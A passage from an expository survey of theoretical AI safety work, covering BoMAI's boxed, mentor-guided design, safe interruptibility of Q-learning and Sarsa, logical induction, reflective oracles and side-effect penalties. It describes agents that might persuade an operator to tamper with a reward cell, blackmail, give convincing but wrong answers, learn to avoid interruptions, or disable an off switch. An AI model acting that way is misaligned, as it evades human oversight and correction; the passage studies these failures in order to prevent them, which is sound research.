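BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model at the start of each episode, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. It also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The chance of this is

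p = min{1, η · IG},

where η is a constant and IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's policy. IG measures how far the episode is likely to move its beliefs (technically, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old). Suppose BoMAI considers two world-models equally likely, and one episode with the mentor would settle which is right. Then IG is log 2, or 0.69. If it is already 99 per cent sure of one of them, IG is only 0.056. With η = 1, these are also the chances that the mentor takes over.

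### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem limits how often BoMAI needs the mentor. An episode yields at least p · IG of information on average, because the mentor takes over with probability p. Since p is at most η · IG, this is at least p²/η. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value:

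E[Σ p²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(π) · w(μ)).

Here Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, a measure of the initial uncertainty, and w(π) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment.

This allows the mentor to keep taking over, but less and less often. If p were 1/i in episode i, for instance, the sum of the squares would be finite, and the mentor would take over about 14 times in the first million episodes. But the bound may be enormous. If a full description of the world and the mentor takes 1,000 bits, and the prior weight halves with each bit, dividing by the two weights multiplies the bound by about 10³⁰¹.

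The main performance theorem is that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, up to a shortfall that tends to zero. The proof first shows that the most probable model comes to predict accurately what happens under both the mentor's policy and BoMAI's own. BoMAI picks the policy with the highest expected reward under this model, so it can't do noticeably worse than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They also expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, since no person learns everything that their observations could teach them, but this is a conjecture because the theorem only compares BoMAI with its mentor.

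Both results assume that BoMAI gives the true environment and the mentor's true policy some prior probability. To ensure this, the authors suggest including every computable function, but BoMAI must then simulate the entire world alongside many other possible worlds. They describe it as "not remotely tractable". The exact agent also seems to be uncomputable. Some of the programs that define its world-models can get stuck in an endless calculation between episodes, and the definition specifies what such a model predicts from then on. Applying that rule requires knowing that a program is stuck, which amounts to solving the halting problem.

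### Making the agent believe in the box

The causal influence diagram of this set-up has no path from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode, so BoMAI has no incentive to control the outside world. But BoMAI acts on its own model of the world, which may include such a path.

An agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number a certain memory cell ends up holding. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, but an agent that believes the second might persuade the operator to have somebody alter the cell after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal influence diagram do not guarantee good behaviour, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues later described more generally.

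The proposed solution is a prior that penalises memory use. Each world-model gets only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ for some β below 1. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of ten billion. A model that holds the outside world fixed during an episode, and computes what happened there afterwards, needs little memory during the episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track them during the episode, which takes more memory.

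That last sentence is only an intuition, so "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with such feedback needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, the paper proves that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches one.

The safety result depends heavily on this assumption and holds only in the long run. For the earlier period, the authors argue informally that BoMAI would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A smaller β also lowers the prior weight of the true model if that model needs much memory, which loosens the bound on how often the mentor must step in.

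BoMAI has a reason to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, so its lack of ambition does not make it honest. The authors consider this a safe failure, since the operator can find the mistake and try again. They also discuss blackmail, but argue that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Ten points from a leaderboard

In the appendix on empirical evidence, Cohen and colleagues test a crude version of the memory assumption, that larger environments need models with more memory. They used published results for standard reinforcement learning tasks from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard and ran no agents themselves. For each task, they took the neural network agents that scored above the median, chose the one whose widest hidden layer was narrowest, and used that layer's width as a measure of memory. They measured a task's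 size by the number of variables in its state.

This gave ten points. The smallest task had 2 variables and a width of 20, and the two largest had 24 variables and widths of 400 and 1,600. Width generally rose with the number of variables, though the task with 3 variables needed a width of only 8.

The authors don't claim to have settled the matter and offer the data mainly to show that researchers could test the assumption. Even for that purpose, the data are only distantly related to it. The assumption compares models that accurately predict one world, whereas the data compare networks that choose actions in different tasks. The authors propose a better test, comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

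AAAI published the paper in 2020. Its algorithm is a mathematical definition that nobody could run, and its data do not measure how BoMAI behaves. The paper is therefore another clear case of a general AI conference accepting safety work without a runnable method. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter published an extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), in an IEEE journal. In that version, the evidence for the memory assumption has its own section in the main text and is mentioned in the abstract. A referee may have requested this, or there may simply have been more space.

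### More agents with mentors

Cohen then studied agents that ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (COLT, 2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible world-models and can defer to a mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it is unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, studies an agent that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when unsure. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the paper's results also limit its probability under the imitator.

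The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) can never rule out that something new will bring a terrible reward, −L, from then on. If L is large enough, even a small suspicion of this lowers the agent's expected reward below a fixed threshold, and a mentor takes over. The agent hands over for safety only a constant number of times. It also lets mentors explore, and over the first T steps the number of exploration steps grows like T^(2/3) · log T. Ignoring constant factors, that is 14 per cent of the first million steps and 2 per cent of the first billion.

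### The case from chess

Cohen and colleagues defend studying agents that nobody can build by comparing BoMAI with minimax, an exhaustive search that would play chess perfectly. They argue that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero without minimax.

Nate Soares made the argument at greater length in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. He starts with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves do not. The Turk was a hoax, as Poe claimed, but Shannon's 1950 paper showed that he was wrong about what machines could do.

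According to Soares, a programmer who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write even a weak chess program, because they lacked the idea of a tree of possible moves. Practical programs search part of the tree and estimate the rest, and these shortcuts make sense only as approximations to the full search. Soares therefore separates problems people could solve with unlimited computing power from those they could not solve even then. He thinks safety researchers should work on the second kind.

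Soares thought AIXI put reinforcement learning in the first group. His example from the second was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict observations and rewards. A planner can use each one to predict how much reward an action will bring, but can't look inside it to find and count carbon atoms. Nobody knew how to write the diamond program, and he concluded that an important concept was missing.

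More recent theory has made limited progress on this. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions, partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power whatever its creators rewarded. But these utilities still depend on the history of actions and percepts, so the agent would need a way to recognise diamond from its percepts.

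### Could unlimited computing power hide the problem?

A commenter on the MIRI post replied that assuming limitless computing power may direct researchers' attention to the wrong place. AIXI can use one complete model of the world and recalculate everything from the smallest particles up. A real agent has to keep several rough models, switch between them, and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision justifies the extra computation. The puzzle for AIXI is what happens to the goal of making diamond when its best model no longer contains carbon atoms as basic objects. This may never arise for a limited agent, because it has no single best model. Such an agent needs a way to keep its models consistent with one another, which the unbounded theory leaves out.

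Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. Soares answered that builders of expert systems could have said the same in the 1970s, when they relied on large collections of special rules. He said that Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of these rules with a general theory. Cannell disputed this history, recalling that graphical models had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems in most others.

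Later developments support Cannell's view of how to build capable systems, since engineers developed today's language models largely by training networks and measuring the results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls brute-force approximations of AIXI more interesting in theory than in practice, because even steady gains in intelligence would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation. The argument is less decisive for safety, where Soares's point was that testing alone can't rule out an unexpected solution that appears only outside the test.

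AIXI also can't correctly represent a world in which it is a machine that somebody might unplug or alter. A program can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses but not AIXI itself, so none of the hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to state such failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Reflective oracles, which the next section covers, are one attempt at a fix.

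BoMAI illustrates both sides of the dispute. The attempt to prove it safe exposed the problem of the memory cell, which the diagram had not revealed. But the proof depends on a particular prior over world-models, and an engineer can copy the sealed room and the short episodes without that prior. An ordinary neural network has no explicit penalty on the memory it uses to model the outside world during an episode. An approximation of BoMAI could therefore keep its visible features but lose the safety guarantee.

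### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, UAI 2016) examines how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid or seek human interruptions. Its results cover both ideal agents and algorithms that run on a laptop.

In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so the robot gets nothing. Carrying boxes is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring the walk outside. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer carrying boxes.

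The trouble is that the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour. Let π be its normal policy and π_INT the one it must follow when interrupted, such as standing still. Its actual policy is

θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π.

I is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because somebody pressed the button, and θ is the chance that the agent then obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if, for some schedule in which θ rises towards 1, its normal policy still becomes optimal for the original task. After any number of interruptions, it should act as if there will never be another.

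A small example shows how an agent can fail. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. Action a gives a reward of 1 every time, but leads to a state where an interruption may force the agent to take an action that gives 0. Action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent where nobody interrupts it. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first plan is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore chooses b and is never interrupted again.

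Whether a standard algorithm makes this mistake depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

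Suppose the estimates in the example are already correct for a world without interruptions. The agent takes action a and is interrupted. The best action in the new state is worth 2 and the forced one is worth 1. Q-learning's target for a is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as it would be without the interruption. Sarsa's target is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, which is below the estimated value of 1.9 for taking b once, so a Sarsa agent that is interrupted repeatedly learns to avoid a.

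Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Sarsa needs a simple modification to be safely interruptible. They also show that even an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible. This result can't cover AIXI with a bad prior, which may never learn to act optimally.

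The guarantee requires θ to start below 1, so the button sometimes fails, because an agent that always obeyed might never explore the states where people interrupt it. The paper proves that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t at step t, for a constant c of at most 1. With c = 1, the button would still fail about one time in 14 after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

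Safe interruptibility is also a weaker property than the willingness to wait in the off-switch game. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to disable the button or to keep it working. If the quickest way to carry a box broke the button, the agent would still choose that way.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" lists an idea, a definition and a set of proofs as its contributions, but no experiments. However, its proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa concern algorithms that engineers already used, so a UAI referee who cared about practice had a reason to value the paper beyond its ideal agent.

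### Where the papers appeared

The conference papers on ideal agents described here appeared at UAI, COLT and AAAI, and none appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The strong form of the common account predicts this, but COLT and UAI were also obvious venues for Hutter and his students, who may never have submitted to NeurIPS.

Two related papers suggest that NeurIPS was open to the theory itself. One extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together. The other, Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, which NeurIPS published in 2009, proves that predictions from the single most probable hypothesis converge to the truth if the truth has nonzero prior probability. BoMAI's proofs depend on this result. Hutter's paper is about prediction, not safety, so it doesn't refute the strong form, but it shows that NeurIPS could accept a theorem from the same line of work a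 decade before BoMAI.

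## Logical induction and reflective oracles

AIXI is defined as having unlimited computing time, so it never has to guess the result of a calculation, as real reasoners do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone without time to work it out should presumably give a probability of about one in ten to its being a 7, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian is therefore certain whether the digit is a 7.

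The researchers, all at MIRI, wanted tools for designing AI systems that reason about computer programs, their own beliefs and their effects on the world. They thought formal logic was poorly suited to self-reference, and probability theory to uncertainty about logic.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. For every sentence φ in some formal language, there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.60 means a probability of 60 per cent, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at that price. Prices change once a day. A theorem prover runs in the background, and by day n it might, for example, have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

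A trader is a program that takes the day number n, runs in time polynomial in n, and outputs a rule for turning market prices into orders. A possible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. Each possible world gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if this value, over all days and all worlds still possible at the time, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

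Suppose the market prices a claim and its negation at $0.60 each. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader owes $1.00 and gains $0.20. If the prices never adjusted, the trader could repeat this every day and be $20 ahead after 100 days, with no risk of loss. It would exploit the market without knowing what the claim was about.

This trader isn't strictly allowed, because orders must vary continuously with prices. A legal version sells e shares of each, where e is the amount by which the two prices together exceed 1, and gains e² a day. At prices of 0.60 each, e is 0.2 and the gain is 0.04. In a logical inductor the trader's total gain must stay finite, so e has to shrink to zero. Another trader, which buys both shares when the prices add up to less than 1, forces the shortfall to zero in the same way.

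The limit on losses excludes traders that profit by raising their stakes indefinitely. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then 1,000, and so on. It would grow richer, but this wouldn't count as exploitation because the amount at risk would have no limit.

Valuing holdings across possible worlds lets traders profit even from statements that nobody can settle. Suppose the theorem prover will eventually prove "φ or ψ" but never φ or ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once the prover lists "φ or ψ", the holding is worth at least $10 in every remaining possible world, although none of the shares will ever pay out.

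### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: it is computable, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more follow from those two. The algorithm lacks at least three of the other five, including efficiency and the ability to choose which questions to think about.

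The proofs all show that if the market lacked the property, some trader could make unlimited money. For instance, if the price of φ swung between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6 each time, so every price must converge. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the theory refutes.

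A logical inductor can also price statements accurately before the theorem prover settles them. Take a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program to the end. Even if the proof of the nth statement arrives only on day 2ⁿ, the statement's price on day n tends to 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements too cheaply and profit as the proofs came in. If the digits of π are unpredictable to anyone with the inductor's computing time, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 0.1.

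The same reasoning applies to the halting problem. The inductor learns to expect programs to stop when it is given an easily generated list of programs that all do. If the programs on the list never stop, it learns not to expect them to stop within any computable time limit. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the probabilities on any particular day may be wrong.

The inductor can also price sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. As n grows, the price tends to 0.50 and stays so close that a trader who sees prices only to limited precision can't profit.

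All these properties describe what happens in the long run. A theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A market could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for a billion days and still meet the criterion, so no finite experiment could show whether a program meets it. An experiment could test a different claim, that some approximation makes good predictions in practice.

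### How to construct the prices

The existence proof is an algorithm with four steps:

1. List all the efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when the polynomial's time limit runs out. A program that has produced no valid order by then doesn't trade that day.
2. Give each trader a budget. Every trader gets one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget in any world still possible.
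3. Combine them into one large trader. Trader k joins on day k, and its copy with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2, the sum of all the weighted budgets. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too.
4. Set the day's prices so that the combined trader can make almost no profit.

The last step adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader wants to buy, or subtracting the number it wants to sell, then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

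In a small example, one sentence trades at price p. One trader values it at 0.7 and orders 0.7 − p shares, with weight ½. Another values it at 0.4 and orders 0.4 − p shares, with weight ¼. The combined order is ½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.4 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, after weighting, the first trader buys 0.05 of a share and the second sells 0.05.

Without continuity, such a price might not exist. If a trader bought the paradoxical sentence at any price below 0.50 and sold it at 0.50 or above, its order would never be zero, so the price could never settle.

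A fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain therefore stays below $1. This means the combined trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

### Computable but far too slow

Each of these steps ends in finite time, so each day's prices are computable, but computing them is nowhere near tractable. If the combined trader dealt in only 20 sentences and the search tried only whole cents, there would still be 101²⁰ (about 10⁴⁰) lists of prices, with up to about a million combinations of true and false to check for each list.

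Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call the running time "abysmal" and write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". A stricter time limit on the traders would make the algorithm faster, but the resulting inductor would detect fewer patterns.

Faster hardware or a cleverer search wouldn't solve the problem of convergence, because no program can calculate how long it will take. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for each sentence, after which its price would stay above 0.99 if it were a theorem, and later deadlines for 0.999 and so on. We could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the paper shows that its price converges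 to something below 1, so the price will eventually be below one of these thresholds after the deadline for it has passed. Either way we would get the right answer. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines, for this logical inductor or any other.

The limiting prices are therefore only limit-computable, so someone who sees a price of 0.97 can't tell whether it will stay there.

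"Logical Induction" defends its approach much as Soares, a co-author, defended ideal agents by pointing to the history of chess. It compares logical induction with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor rather than with methods that engineers use. Solomonoff's scheme consults many experts, rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, and the paper points out that many practical methods in statistics and machine learning do the same. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the practical methods came from the theory, or that logical induction will lead to practical methods of its own.

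### A long preprint and a short paper

The full account of logical induction is a preprint of more than 120 pages, most of them proofs. The following year, TARK published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). It states the criterion and the main properties, sketches a few arguments, and refers readers to the preprint for the proofs and the construction. TARK's referees thus accepted a paper that had no experiments and stated that an algorithm exists without describing how it works.

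The short version seems written for philosophers and logicians, who would recognise the term "logical non-omniscience". It adds a comparison with work in epistemic logic, the study of reasoning about knowledge. It also repeats the inductor's drawbacks: it wastes resources, makes no decisions, and has its good properties only in the long run, "with poor convergence bounds".

None of this shows how machine learning referees would have judged the work, and the lack of a machine learning publication is not evidence that they rejected it.

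### Agents that reason about their equals

An agent that has to predict another agent as capable as itself faces a different problem. If each predicts the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes. AIXI has a version of this problem because none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI.

Game theorists know this as the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, provided that each gives some probability (the "grain of truth") to what the others are actually doing. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that class.

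Small classes with this property were already known. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever". A player who expects the other to defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may not be in it.

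*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructed a class of strategies that contains both every computable strategy and the best responses. The construction uses reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and others had introduced the year before.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

An oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, on input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is greater than p, and no if the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p. When neither is true, it may give either answer or choose at random.

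This freedom removes the paradox. Take a program that queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below ½, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making a = 1. If a were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making a = 0. Only a = ½ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

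A program that never stops outputs neither 0 nor 1. The oracle may then give either answer, so its answer doesn't reveal whether the program stops. The argument against a general test for halting therefore doesn't rule out reflective oracles. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use them as a reliable test for halting.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, whose values V lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

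(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes α. These values depend on what the other agents will do, and the other agents consult the oracle as well. But nobody has to simulate anybody, because the rules already make all the oracle's answers consistent with one another. The best response of a Bayesian agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, which puts it back in the class it was reasoning about.

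When the two actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may randomise. This makes equilibrium possible in games that require random play, such as matching pennies. In that game, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

### Why the oracle is limit-computable

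The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues supplied a search procedure. At stage k, it keeps a table of answers to the first k questions, each a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to look for contradictions. Then it tries to extend the table to one more question at greater precision, and backtracks if every extension leads to a contradiction.

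Each stage has finitely many possible tables, and a full oracle is known to exist, so the search revises each stage only finitely often and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. However, stage 10 already has about 10³⁰ possible tables. The claim in the abstract that the results can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely" is correct, but a user who stopped the search would not know how close the approximation was.

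### What the grain of truth paper proves

If the agents know the game they are playing, each can play a best response to all the others. For any computable game, these strategies are limit-computable. This covers competitive and cooperative games, including games with no fixed end.

Agents that must also learn the game may fail. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three but would win every round by always playing heads. The second would win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. Neither tries anything new, because each started with a bad prior of the kind that can trap AIXI.

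Thompson sampling, described in the previous section, solves this problem. Agents that use it explore enough to learn the game, and the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response tends to 1. The guarantee covers only situations that come up in play, since agents can't learn about parts of a game they never reach.

"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" appeared at UAI in 2016. It has no experiments, and its abstract describes the results as "purely theoretical". The proofs about several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis. UAI, like TARK, is open to theory, so this acceptance doesn't contradict the strong form of the common account.

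### Corrections and descendants

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to the problem nine years later in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They write that the UAI paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. That paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. For Bayesian players who know the game, it said only that convergence followed immediately from the 1993 theorem. The new preprint fully proves that case and extends reflective oracles from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number.

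The UAI referees had accepted the paper with this gap in it, and a gridworld experiment would hardly have exposed it, because the fault lay in a definition and a missing argument. This gives some support to the founders of the alignment journal, who want foundational work assessed more strictly. The correction has no experiments and no efficient algorithm, though it shows that all its strategies are limit-computable.

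Wyeth and colleagues also use reflective oracles to build an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. This answers a question from *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, which Hutter and others published at NeurIPS in 2023. That paper is about universal agents in general, not safety, but its acceptance, like that of Hutter's 2009 NeurIPS paper, suggests that the conference was open to this type of theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2025 preprint cited earlier, also studies agents that predict themselves, and applies the idea to groups of agents that run similar algorithms.

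A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (TARK 2023), extends the approach to decisions by replacing the traders with hypotheses that each pair a recommended action with a promised reward. It defines a rational agent as one that keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those whose recommendations earn the promised reward. The paper again contributes a definition and theorems about it, including results on how such agents behave in games with one another.

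Vanessa Kosoy leads a research programme called infra-Bayesianism, which starts from a related worry that the true environment may be too complex to be among an agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and the agent then prepares for the worst case in that range. Alexander Appel and Kosoy used this approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (COLT 2025) to prove limits on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but they set aside how much computation the agent would need.

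## The same ideas with and without experiments

The researchers below published several versions of their ideas, but nobody submitted the same manuscript twice and changed only the experiments. The later versions also had better theorems, some new co-authors and a larger audience that already knew the problem, so the new experiments may have contributed little to any acceptance. The comparisons are better evidence of what an experiment added to the theory than of whether acceptance required one. One line of work reached NeurIPS with no experiments.

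### Side effects on small grids

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several penalties of the form

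r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b).

Here r is the ordinary reward, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the new state s′ departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max{R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0}, summed over all states x.

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

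Suppose a grid has 20 states and a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box aside makes 2 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1β, and pushing it into a corner makes 12 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.6β. With β = 10, the penalty for the corner is 5 higher, which justifies a few extra steps to avoid it if each step has a penalty of 1. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. If it can't in either case, both moves get the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter path.

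Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the reachable states with arbitrary goals. Their agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect after action a if its goal were auxiliary goal i. The n auxiliary goals can be random. The hope is that an agent which stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Because of the absolute value, the agent also pays for gaining abilities. This made a difference in a test with an off switch. With a baseline in which the agent never acts, penalties that counted only losses let it disable the switch, while penalties that counted gains as well did not.

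The baseline matters as much as the measure. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so when that outcome was the baseline, many of the penalties led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in the sushi, vase and box gridworlds, averaged over 20 runs.

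The test was somewhat generous because the researchers chose the β for each penalty that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wants, which was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure would not need the penalty. The researchers also wrote that the exact version of relative reachability is intractable beyond gridworlds, since it compares all pairs of states, and that the field needed theory about the bad incentives they had found.

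Their manuscript has no theorems, and two 2020 NeurIPS papers still cite it as a preprint. The first paper on attainable utility appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society. NeurIPS then accepted papers on both ideas in 2020, one with more theory and the other with a much larger experiment.

### More theory for one, more scale for the other

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. It gives the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete a possible next task. If each state x is equally likely to be the next goal, and the agent needs N steps to reach x, the extra reward is proportional to the average of γᴺ over all x.

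That reward alone would give the agent an incentive to interfere, as in the sushi problem. In a world that moves permanently from state A to state B unless the agent prevents it, the agent can reach both states from A but can't return to A from B. The paper shows that the agent will keep the world in A unless goal B is more than 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as goal A, which is 100 times when γ = 0.99.

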